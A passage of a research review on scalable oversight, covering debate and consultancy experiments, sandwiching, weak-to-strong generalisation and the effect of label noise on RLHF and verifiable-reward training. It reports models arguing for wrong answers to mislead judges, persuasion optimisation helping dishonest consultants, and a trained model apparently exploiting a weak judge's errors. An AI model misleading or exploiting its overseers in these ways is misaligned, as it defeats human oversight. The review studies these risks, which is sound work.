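The table shows how the experiments differ in design. The accuracies for the single-turn experiment are from the group containing about half the questions, and those for the two-turn experiment are from the first bonus scheme.

| | Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Khan and colleagues |
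|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly experienced debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Length | One argument each | Argument and counter-argument | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Debaters' quotes only | Debaters' quotes only |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
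| Comparison | Story and quotes | Story and quotes | Consultant, wrong half the time | Consultant, wrong half the time |
| Accuracy in comparison | 73% | 75% | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy with debate | 72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |

The accuracies in different columns are not comparable, since each team also picked its questions differently. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows how much this can matter, with debates leading to the right verdict on 82.5% of easier questions but only 65.7% of harder ones.

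The choice of comparison probably matters most. Parrish's two experiments measured what arguments add when a reader already has the story and some well-chosen quotes. The later experiments measured whether an opponent makes it harder for an adviser to mislead somebody who has no other source. Arguments can be valuable for preventing this even if they add nothing to the story and quotes. Khan and colleagues found something similar to Parrish's result when the judge was a model, which was considerably more accurate when the debaters could supply only quotes than when they could also argue.

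Judges in the first two experiments could also check the story themselves, if only briefly, so they needed less help. Being able to question the debaters seems less important, because human judges in Khan's experiment were exactly as accurate without it.

The New York researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges came from the same pool, but debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new evidence per round as people did, and often repeated quotes it had already given. It was also worse at misleading judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the researchers added GPT-4 only in July 2023, when the mix of participants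 had changed. Still, it suggests that debate's advantage can depend on the debaters' skill, even when the judges are much the same.

These experiments don't establish that debate needs practised judges to work, though it may. The studies with positive results had better judges, but they also had better incentives, hidden stories, longer exchanges and an easier comparison.

### Working with an unreliable assistant

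People can also supervise a model by talking to it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists check the result at the end.

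For example, people with no medical training might try, without consulting doctors or textbooks, to make a model give sound medical advice. Doctors would then review the advice. The participants are in the same position as anyone overseeing a model more capable than any person, except that the doctors can check whether they succeeded. In a full experiment, the participants would keep adjusting or retraining the model until they were satisfied.

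Bowman and colleagues simplified this. Their participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF, and published answer keys replaced the specialists. In one task, participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. In the other, they had five minutes to answer four-option questions from QuALITY.

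Ten people took part, five on each task. Surge, one of the data suppliers Barnes had discussed, selected and trained them and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. The researchers thought all ten participants made a serious effort, and each participant sent several pages of comments.

They then excluded the most accurate person in each group, because both had beaten the model without its help. Labelling projects normally drop the worst workers, but sandwiching requires participants who lack some ability that the model has. Including these two people would have changed the average unaided scores given below to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the reading questions.

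| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, by published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than they did alone and better than the model did alone. They reported some sensible methods, such as asking for a quote and then searching the story for it, turning each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation so that the model wouldn't defend an earlier mistake. Nobody had assigned them a scheme, but some of these methods amount to dividing a question into smaller ones, as in amplification.

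Combining four people's answers improved accuracy by nine points on the reading questions but by less than three on the exam questions. This is probably because people more often made the same mistakes on the exam questions, perhaps after seeing the same false claims from the same model. Even when the combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

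#### A shortcut that raises accuracy

The participants may not have needed those methods to do well. Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants were most accurate when they did not consult the model. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answers.

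A rough calculation shows that this shortcut alone could produce about the score participants got with the model's help. If they knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed on the rest, they would score about 57% unaided, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%. Their actual score was 75.4%.

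This doesn't prove that they used the shortcut. The model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and hard questions lead to longer conversations. On the reading questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy, and few people could have known those answers in advance. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both of its members even if nobody checks the model's work.

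The shortcut matters for Barnes's claim because it would be an execution error that improves the results. The instructions for the reading task told participants to answer from their own understanding and warned against just asking the assistant for the answer. The instructions for the exam questions were only slightly different. A participant who asked for the answer anyway would still have scored well. As models take on questions that fewer people can answer, the same habit becomes accepting every answer the model gives, and people are no longer supervising it. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice until it was too late.

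### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues also ran a larger experiment of their own, published in 2026, in which people could check the model's claims against outside sources. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, hired through Upwork after completing a miniature version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

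For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guidance made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so anybody who accepted all of them would have done about as well in a few seconds per question. In an earlier trial with 192 people and a weaker model, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers 73%.

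Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had looked for a contradiction and found none. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another researched each suggested question and took the model's answer as confirmed because everything they found agreed with it.

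The participant who worked through the whole list did more or less what a developer would want from a conscientious labeller, so this was not a failure to follow instructions. But specialists judged that only 39% of the model's suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer when the model was wrong. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly. Participants started out believing, correctly, that the model was right most of the time. They mostly made difficulty errors, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, made these worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the list may have encouraged people to follow it mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

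#### Advisers who get better at persuading

Wrong answers can also become more convincing when a model learns what persuades its judges. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Such a judge may have read every word and asked reasonable questions, but she couldn't weigh a quote that nobody showed her.

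Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments lowered a model judge's accuracy in consultancies, where the consultant has no opponent, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. In debates, it raised the same judge's accuracy, because debaters became relatively better at arguing for the right answer. Adding an opponent counteracted misleading arguments here, and a more obedient judge would not have done so.

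However, the consultants in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This favours debate in the comparison, since a judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%. A real assistant normally gives the answer it considers best. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight scheme than with a leading model that chose its own answer to defend. Debate may still be the better choice if the model is trying to deceive its judge, but developers would have to estimate how likely that is, because the experiments don't measure it.

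### The missing experiment

None of these studies deliberately varied how well people followed instructions while keeping the scheme the same. They changed the arguments, the debaters, the bonuses or the help available. They generally screened people once, before the main task, and then measured those who passed. The change in bonuses in the two-turn experiment comes closest, but it altered the instructions and rewards as well as the judges' behaviour.

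A direct test could use finished debates on questions with known answers. Every judge would read the same transcripts, so differences in the debating couldn't affect the comparison. Judges would not be able to ask questions, but in Khan's experiment, being able to ask them made no difference to accuracy.

The researchers could then control how often lapses happen by hiding part of the material. In 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40% of debates, chosen at random, the judge would not see the last round. This imitates somebody who stops reading early. It isn't quite realistic, though, because people who skim choose what to skip and often skip the same things. A second version should therefore try to change how carefully judges read. One randomly chosen group would get thorough training and a bonus for reading everything, and the other would get the bare instructions and a flat fee. The bonus must not depend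 on right answers, or it would also reward guessing well and deferring to a persuasive debater.

The researchers would need to measure compliance separately from accuracy. They could ask judges to note which earlier claim each statement answers, and some transcripts could contain traps like those in the single-turn experiment. They would repeat the experiment with consultancy and with simple ratings of a single answer, because Barnes's claim is about which schemes need careful people.

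If lapses merely reverse a random share *e* of the verdicts, the expected result is easy to work out. An accuracy of *a* becomes

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

and the difference between any two schemes shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. Debate's lead in Khan's experiment would fall from ten points to eight with 10% of verdicts reversed, and to four with 30%. That is a slope with no threshold. If debate lost its lead much faster than this while simple ratings held up, it would support the claim that the interactive schemes need more reliable people. A sudden collapse at some rate of lapses would be evidence for a true minimum. A single debate verdict may well be too short a task to show one, so the researchers should also test a scheme with many dependent steps, such as amplification.

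The same experiment could compare the effects of carelessness and false beliefs. Fictional stories leave little room for misconceptions, so the counterintuitive physics questions from the OpenAI debates would suit it better. Half of the careful judges and half of the careless ones would first get a short lesson correcting a relevant misconception. This would show whether an hour of teaching people to follow instructions improves verdicts more than an hour of teaching them physics, and whether the answer depends on the scheme.

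The experiment would have to be fairly large. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 540 judgements in each of four groups, or some 2,150 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that careless judging eliminates a ten-point lead for debate over consultancy. They would need more if each person's judgements tend to resemble one another. Detecting a loss of only five points would take four times as many, about 8,600. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements across their project, so a well-funded team could run even the larger version.

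## Experiments on how much label error training tolerates

Developers might not need such careful labellers, because a model can learn the right rule from labels that are partly wrong. If training by itself removes most labelling errors, Barnes's minimum is very low, and most of the money spent on careful labelling is wasted.

How well training tolerates label errors depends on their pattern. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 labelled leases to predict whether the tenant can leave without a penalty. In 900 of them, the first relevant clause settles the question. In the other 100, that clause suggests the tenant can, but a later clause takes away the deposit, so the right answer is no. Two groups of labellers each label all the leases with 90% accuracy. One group reads every lease in full but enters the wrong answer for one in ten, at random. The other never reads past the first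 relevant clause, so it mislabels exactly the 100 leases where a later clause changes the answer.

In the first set, about 90 of the 100 leases with a later clause still have the right label, so the evidence favours the right rule. In the second set, all 100 have the wrong label, so the rule "ignore later clauses" fits the data perfectly. More labels would help the model in the first case but would only reinforce the wrong rule in the second.

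Random errors still increase the number of labels needed. If labellers flip a random share *e* of yes-or-no labels, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its original strength, and as a rule of thumb the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2*e*)². Training then needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped, 6 times as many at 30%, and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

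### Strong models trained on weak labels

A capable model might avoid learning even consistent label errors if it already has the relevant knowledge. For example, a model trained on thousands of contracts may need the labels only to identify which question to answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human labeller.

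They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and had it label a fresh set of examples. Next they trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

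(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and that copy, or about 42% of the gap, whereas a student that exactly copied its supervisor would have recovered none of it.

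The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on ethics, common sense and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
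| First move in chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

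The last task, the one RLHF depends on, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without further work, RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

#### Errors that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of label error at the same level of accuracy. In a simplified experiment on science questions, the supervisor used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly, and the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

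They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student recovered to about the supervisor's accuracy before the flips but no further, so training had removed the random errors and kept the consistent ones.

In an extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, along the lines of "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Rewarding confidence recovered under 5%, down from around 80%.

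Human errors may be easy for a model to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the student models in their experiments were not specifically trained to predict the mistakes of small models. Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when the supervisor is a person. Common misconceptions seem especially easy to copy because they appear many times in a model's training text. The students may also have had an unrealistic advantage, because their training text probably contained questions much like those in the test.

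A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise finds that the supervisor's quality limits the student, and that a student trained too much on weak labels overfits to them.

These results pose the same problem for Barnes as majority voting does. Training removes scattered mistakes but tends to keep misconceptions, unless the model can already get the answer right and the training method lets its answers differ from the labels. If such a method can be made to work, developers may not need better educated labellers either, but Burns and colleagues found none that worked on every task.

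### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many weak labels, fewer good ones, or a mixture. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best mixture. They used yes-or-no versions of language tasks, mostly ones from the weak-to-strong experiments. A good label was the correct answer and cost a notional $1. A weak label came from a half-billion-parameter model and cost $0.10. Their basic method trained an eight-billion-parameter model first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

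The best plan depended on the budget. Up to about $64, it was to buy only weak labels, because the developer could afford too few good ones to teach the model much. Between roughly $256 and $512, a mixture was best. The weak labels improved the model as much as they could, and a small number of good ones then improved it further. From about $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels.

They also compared this basic method with several alternatives. One put two labelled examples before every question. Another spent the money for good labels on the questions the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. A third did no training and put weakly labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks, with the best mixture of labels for each budget.

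| Budget | Basic method | Share of its labels that were weak | With two examples in front of each question | Good labels for the least certain questions | Examples in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% | 60% | 58% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% | 58% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% | 58% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% | 58% |

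Because weak labels are cheap, they take up a smaller share of the budget than of the labels. When 90% of the labels are weak, they account for about half of the money, and when 30% are weak, for only about 4%. Repeat runs usually differed by one to three points, so many of the differences between methods could be noise. Mallen and Belrose also tried rewarding confidence, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but it did not help much here.

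Their results count against the idea that enough cheap labels make quality unimportant. Weak labels were worth buying mainly when good ones were unaffordable, and the best mixture they tested at the largest budget contained no weak labels. Larger models also needed fewer labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 good labels brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not reliably do so for an eight-billion-parameter one. Hilton asked how much data alignment needs. If this trend continues, the amount may be small enough for developers to pay for careful work on every item.

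None of these labels came from people. The small model's errors came from lack of ability, so they resemble difficulty errors more than carelessness. The ten-to-one price ratio was also an assumption. One reader welcomed the paper as a first attempt at an important question but thought it had not yet answered the question. He wanted cleaner comparisons between model sizes and more realistic data, particularly preferences about difficult agentic tasks. He added that it might eventually be worth using human labellers, in case their errors differ in important ways from a weak model's.

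### Noise in preference data

Several teams have deliberately corrupted the kind of comparisons that RLHF uses. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter model to score summaries and chat replies, and treated its scores as the truth. They then introduced errors into 5 to 50% of the comparisons and trained a much smaller model on the result using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. They measured how often the trained model's output beat that of the same model before this training.

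Each additional ten points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly on balance at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse. The factor of 1 − 2*e* roughly predicts this pattern, because the same ten points of noise remove a much larger share of the remaining signal when little of it is left.

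Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: flipping comparisons at random, making errors more likely when two replies were close in quality, and adding a random amount to each reply's score before comparing. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. The researchers inferred that only the rate of noise matters, not its type. That conclusion is too broad, because they did not test a consistent bias, such as labellers who always prefer the longer reply. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that such labellers would have done more lasting damage.

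Other work on DPO has found similar losses. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. A variant designed to resist noise was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy also fell, from 66.2% to 58.8%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the training objective for random flips if the developer knows how often they occur.

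This kind of correction needs an error rate that fits the data, and a single average may not. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes noise to cognitive errors and social biases, and represents it with one rate below 50%. But if 70% of labellers share a misconception, the error rate on the questions it affects is 70%, even if the average over all questions is only 10%.

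Developers may also miss the damage if they check only how well a model predicts labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added label noise barely changed two models' accuracy on test comparisons (one improved slightly), but the win rates of the text they wrote declined.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of tests that a program must pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model typically writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The check can be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much these errors matter.

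Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and reversed some of the test results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave a model wrong answers to mathematics problems. They also trained five models to turn questions into database queries, using 600 examples from a public dataset. When they corrected the examples by hand, they found errors in 372 (62%) of the human annotators' answers.

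| Study | Error | Share wrong | Effect compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All test results for a problem reversed together, with a fresh draw each time the problem came up | 5 to 20% | Within 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | The same | 30% | About 2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Each test result reversed separately, also with fresh draws | 10% | About 5 points lower |
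| Plesner and colleagues | A 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results | Varied | About 3 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter model predicted them | Varied | About 20 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answers written by a model, the same throughout training | 10% | 1.5% lower |
| Zhu and Kang | The same | 100% | 9.8% lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Human annotators' errors in database queries, the same throughout training | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1% lower |

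Plesner and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than their title suggests. They tested on only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise. They ran most other comparisons only once or twice, and they don't claim to have found a safe error rate or any resistance to persistent biases.

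The two papers' results conflict less than their titles imply, because their experiments used different kinds of error. If errors are drawn at random each time a solution is graded, a correct solution still earns its reward 80% of the time at 20% noise. Real mistakes in a dataset are instead fixed in the answer key, so a correct solution to an affected problem never earns a reward, however often the model tries.

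*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that explains the difference. For each problem, let *J* be the chance that the check accepts a right solution minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect check has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts at random has 0. In this theory, if *J* is above zero, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect check, but more slowly. If *J* is below zero, training makes the model worse. In the paper's experiments with a small model on programming problems, training also switched from improving the model to making it worse when *J* fell below zero.

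This is a true threshold, but a very low one, since the check only has to be better than chance. It does, however, have to be better than chance on each kind of problem. A check that randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a *J* of 0.8 on every problem, so the model should eventually learn them all. A check that is perfect on 90 problems out of 100 and always wrong on the other 10 also has an average *J* of 0.8, but the model would learn the wrong answers to those 10 problems.

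Zhu and Kang found that correcting the rewards for noise did not help much. They tried five improved training methods on mathematics data in which half the answers were wrong, and all five were 3.1 to 7.3% behind ordinary training on correct answers. One method was a correction from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), and they gave it the actual error rate.

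#### Gains from rewards that teach nothing

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely wrong answers brought a model to within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because software failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. After they removed those answers, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Training the model on random numbers made it worse than it was before training.

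Other researchers explain such gains differently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links them to shortcuts through which models retrieve memorised answers, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, where a model has already trained on the test problems. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. If any of these explanations is right, the model improved without learning much from the labels, so the improvement is weak evidence of how good labels need to be.

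### From final labels to the people inside the process

All of these experiments corrupted the final label or reward. In amplification and debate, people also help produce the answer being labelled, and the experiments don't show whether training tolerates human errors in producing that answer.

Flipping a final label doesn't change the lease or the model's answer, but a labeller who forgets to ask about clause 62 changes what everyone after her sees. Errors at each step also accumulate, so a rate that would hardly matter in final labels can ruin most of the results of a long task. A model might still learn the right rule if those results were wrong in many different ways, but probably not if labellers tend to skip the same things.

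Training also averages out errors less reliably when the model learns a procedure. Suppose one in ten of the records used for amplification omits a necessary subquestion. A model that always takes the most likely next step will include the subquestion every time, but a model that samples its steps in the same proportions as the records will omit it about a tenth of the time, however many records it is trained on.

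The results carry over better to debate, at least when a developer uses verdicts only as a training reward. A judge who occasionally records the wrong winner is then much like a noisy check. But debaters can also learn which mistakes a judge makes, whereas most of the noise in these experiments didn't depend on what the model did. The closest example of an exploitable judge was the 4-billion-parameter model in Plesner and colleagues' work. As training went on, it gave higher rewards while the programs did worse on the real tests. This happened in a single run, and they don't claim to know the mechanism, but it is what one would expect if the model being trained had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

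Some oversight involves no training. If a reviewer has to decide whether a piece of code is safe to run, for example, no other labels can correct her decision. Burns and colleagues regard weak-to-strong generalisation, which gets more out of flawed labels, as complementary to scalable oversight, which tries to improve the labels.

Researchers also need some reliable labels to find out whether a model has learned from unreliable ones. Every experiment here measured success against answers, scores or preferences that the researchers treated as correct. Zhu and Kang tested their database models on a benchmark in which other people had already corrected 161 of 498 items, because errors in the original could have hidden the effect they were looking for. The dispute over wrong answers in mathematics arose partly because nobody had checked carefully enough whether those answers were wrong. Getting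 reliable labels takes researchers' time, so Barnes's concern about that time applies here too.

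## How reliably labellers follow instructions, and what raises it

Developers seldom know how often their labellers follow instructions as written. They usually measure something easier, such as how often a labeller gives the expected answer or agrees with a colleague. Carelessness, false beliefs, hard questions and differences of taste can all lower either score, so a developer can't tell from a poor score which of these to fix.

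### Test questions with known answers

The most direct method is to hide gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, among the ordinary ones. For example, a developer might include a lease that a lawyer has already worked through. A wrong answer could come from any of the three kinds of error, and the score doesn't show which.

An attention check is a narrower test. For example, a sentence halfway through the lease might tell the reader to answer "unsure" whatever the other clauses provide. Following it requires no legal knowledge, so a labeller who misses it has made an execution error. Passing the check shows only that the labeller read that one sentence. Parrish and colleagues set similar traps for their crowdworkers.

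Gold questions are better at exposing bad labellers than at certifying excellent ones. The table shows how many gold questions a labeller must answer without a mistake before the developer can be 95% confident that her error rate is below a given level.

| Error rate to rule out | Gold questions needed, all answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A labeller working on a hundred-step decomposition must make no more than about one error per thousand steps. Certifying that one labeller is this reliable would take about 3,000 gold questions. Pooling the answers of many labellers is quicker, but it gives only their average error rate.

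The "known" answers can also be wrong, even when experts wrote them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems, each with tests that a solution must pass. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems to fix errors in 42% of them. A test usually rejects a correct solution because its writer didn't foresee that solution, and errors in very hard mathematics are more likely to come from faulty reasoning than from not reading the brief. Errors in an answer key penalise good labellers. If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a labeller who never errs will still fail about 7% of the time on a test that requires at least eight right answers out of ten.

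### Agreement corrected for chance

When nobody knows the right answers, developers compare labellers with each other. Raw agreement can look impressive simply because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two labellers check 100 replies for offensive content and each flags ten. If they flagged replies at random, they would on average both pass 81 and both flag one, so they would agree on 82. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each had flagged half of the replies, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two labellers, and weighted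 kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

Kappa still doesn't show why people disagree. The three pairs of labellers below all answer yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally common.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement | Kappa | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slips on a random 10% of questions | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| Each slips as often, and both hold a misconception that affects 30% of questions | 82% | 0.64 | 66% |
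| Neither slips, but 36% of questions are matters of taste, on which each is equally likely to go either way | 82% | 0.64 | No answer is wrong |

A developer who sees only how often each pair agrees might retrain all six people, which would waste the third pair's time. To tell the pairs apart, the developer could ask each labeller the same questions again some weeks later. The careless labellers would contradict themselves on 18% of questions, while the third pair would give the same answers if their tastes were stable. Gold questions would then reveal the misconception.

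Another clue to whether labellers are careless is whether they disagree on the same items as experts. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), three experts and then crowdworkers judged how sentences related a drug to a disease. On the 20 items where all three experts agreed, the crowd gave the experts' answer every time, with an average agreement score of 92%. On the 40 where only two experts agreed, the crowd's score fell to 50%. The same pool of workers judged both sets, so carelessness can't easily explain the drop.

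### What labelling projects have found

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight leading reward models to look for errors in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. All eight models scored the rejected reply higher on 7.1% of comparisons, and most of them did on another 18.7%.

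Reward models can be wrong too, so three people relabelled 160 of the comparisons, 40 from each level of agreement with the models. They could also mark both replies as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers then sorted the doubtful cases by cause.

| Cause | All eight models, and most of the new labellers, contradict the old label | Both replies are bad | The new labellers disagree |
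|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The user's question was a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Labellers cared about different qualities | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Labellers set the bar at different heights | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies were harmful, false or irrelevant | 18% | 75% | 4% |

Mislabelling accounts for most of the first column and almost none of the last, so disagreement between people was a very poor sign of carelessness here. The mislabelled cases look like execution errors. In one, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for *other* activities. The labeller preferred a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together, which is an unlikely choice for someone who had read the question.

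By these figures, clear mislabelling in the first group affects at most about 4.5% of the whole dataset. This estimate is rough because it comes from at most 40 comparisons and the other groups probably contain some mislabelling too. (The 64% must be the share of the group's doubtful cases that were mistakes, since the column adds up to 100%, although Yeh and colleagues at one point describe it as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group.) RLHF can easily cope with 4.5% of labels being wrong at random, but if labellers erred as often at each step of an amplification task, more than a third of ten-step tasks would contain an error.

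#### People who disagree with themselves

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to asking labellers the same question twice. Their 33 labellers, recruited through a graduate computer science course, had an hour of interactive training. The labellers then judged 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic-HH in two tasks, at different times and in a different order. In one task they rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they said which of the two replies was better, if either.

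| Whose preferences | Same preference | Same, or one had no preference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, comparing replies directly | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Two people, judging by their ratings | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| One person, comparisons against his or her own ratings | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

People contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other, so lasting differences in taste can explain only part of the disagreement. The rest might come from lapses of attention, or, as Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect, from people using different standards for rating and comparing. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because nobody did the same task twice. People also had few instructions to break, because the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of views.

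Few of the pairs were inherently hard to judge. The pairs on which two people differed widely were mostly different in the two tasks, with an overlap of about a quarter. The drug and disease sentences gave the opposite result, perhaps because that task had definite categories and judging the pairs did not.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an even larger mismatch. Ratings of two replies disagreed with the direct ranking in 60% of comparisons, both for people and for AI models. Since models don't get bored, this suggests that the form of the question causes much of the inconsistency.

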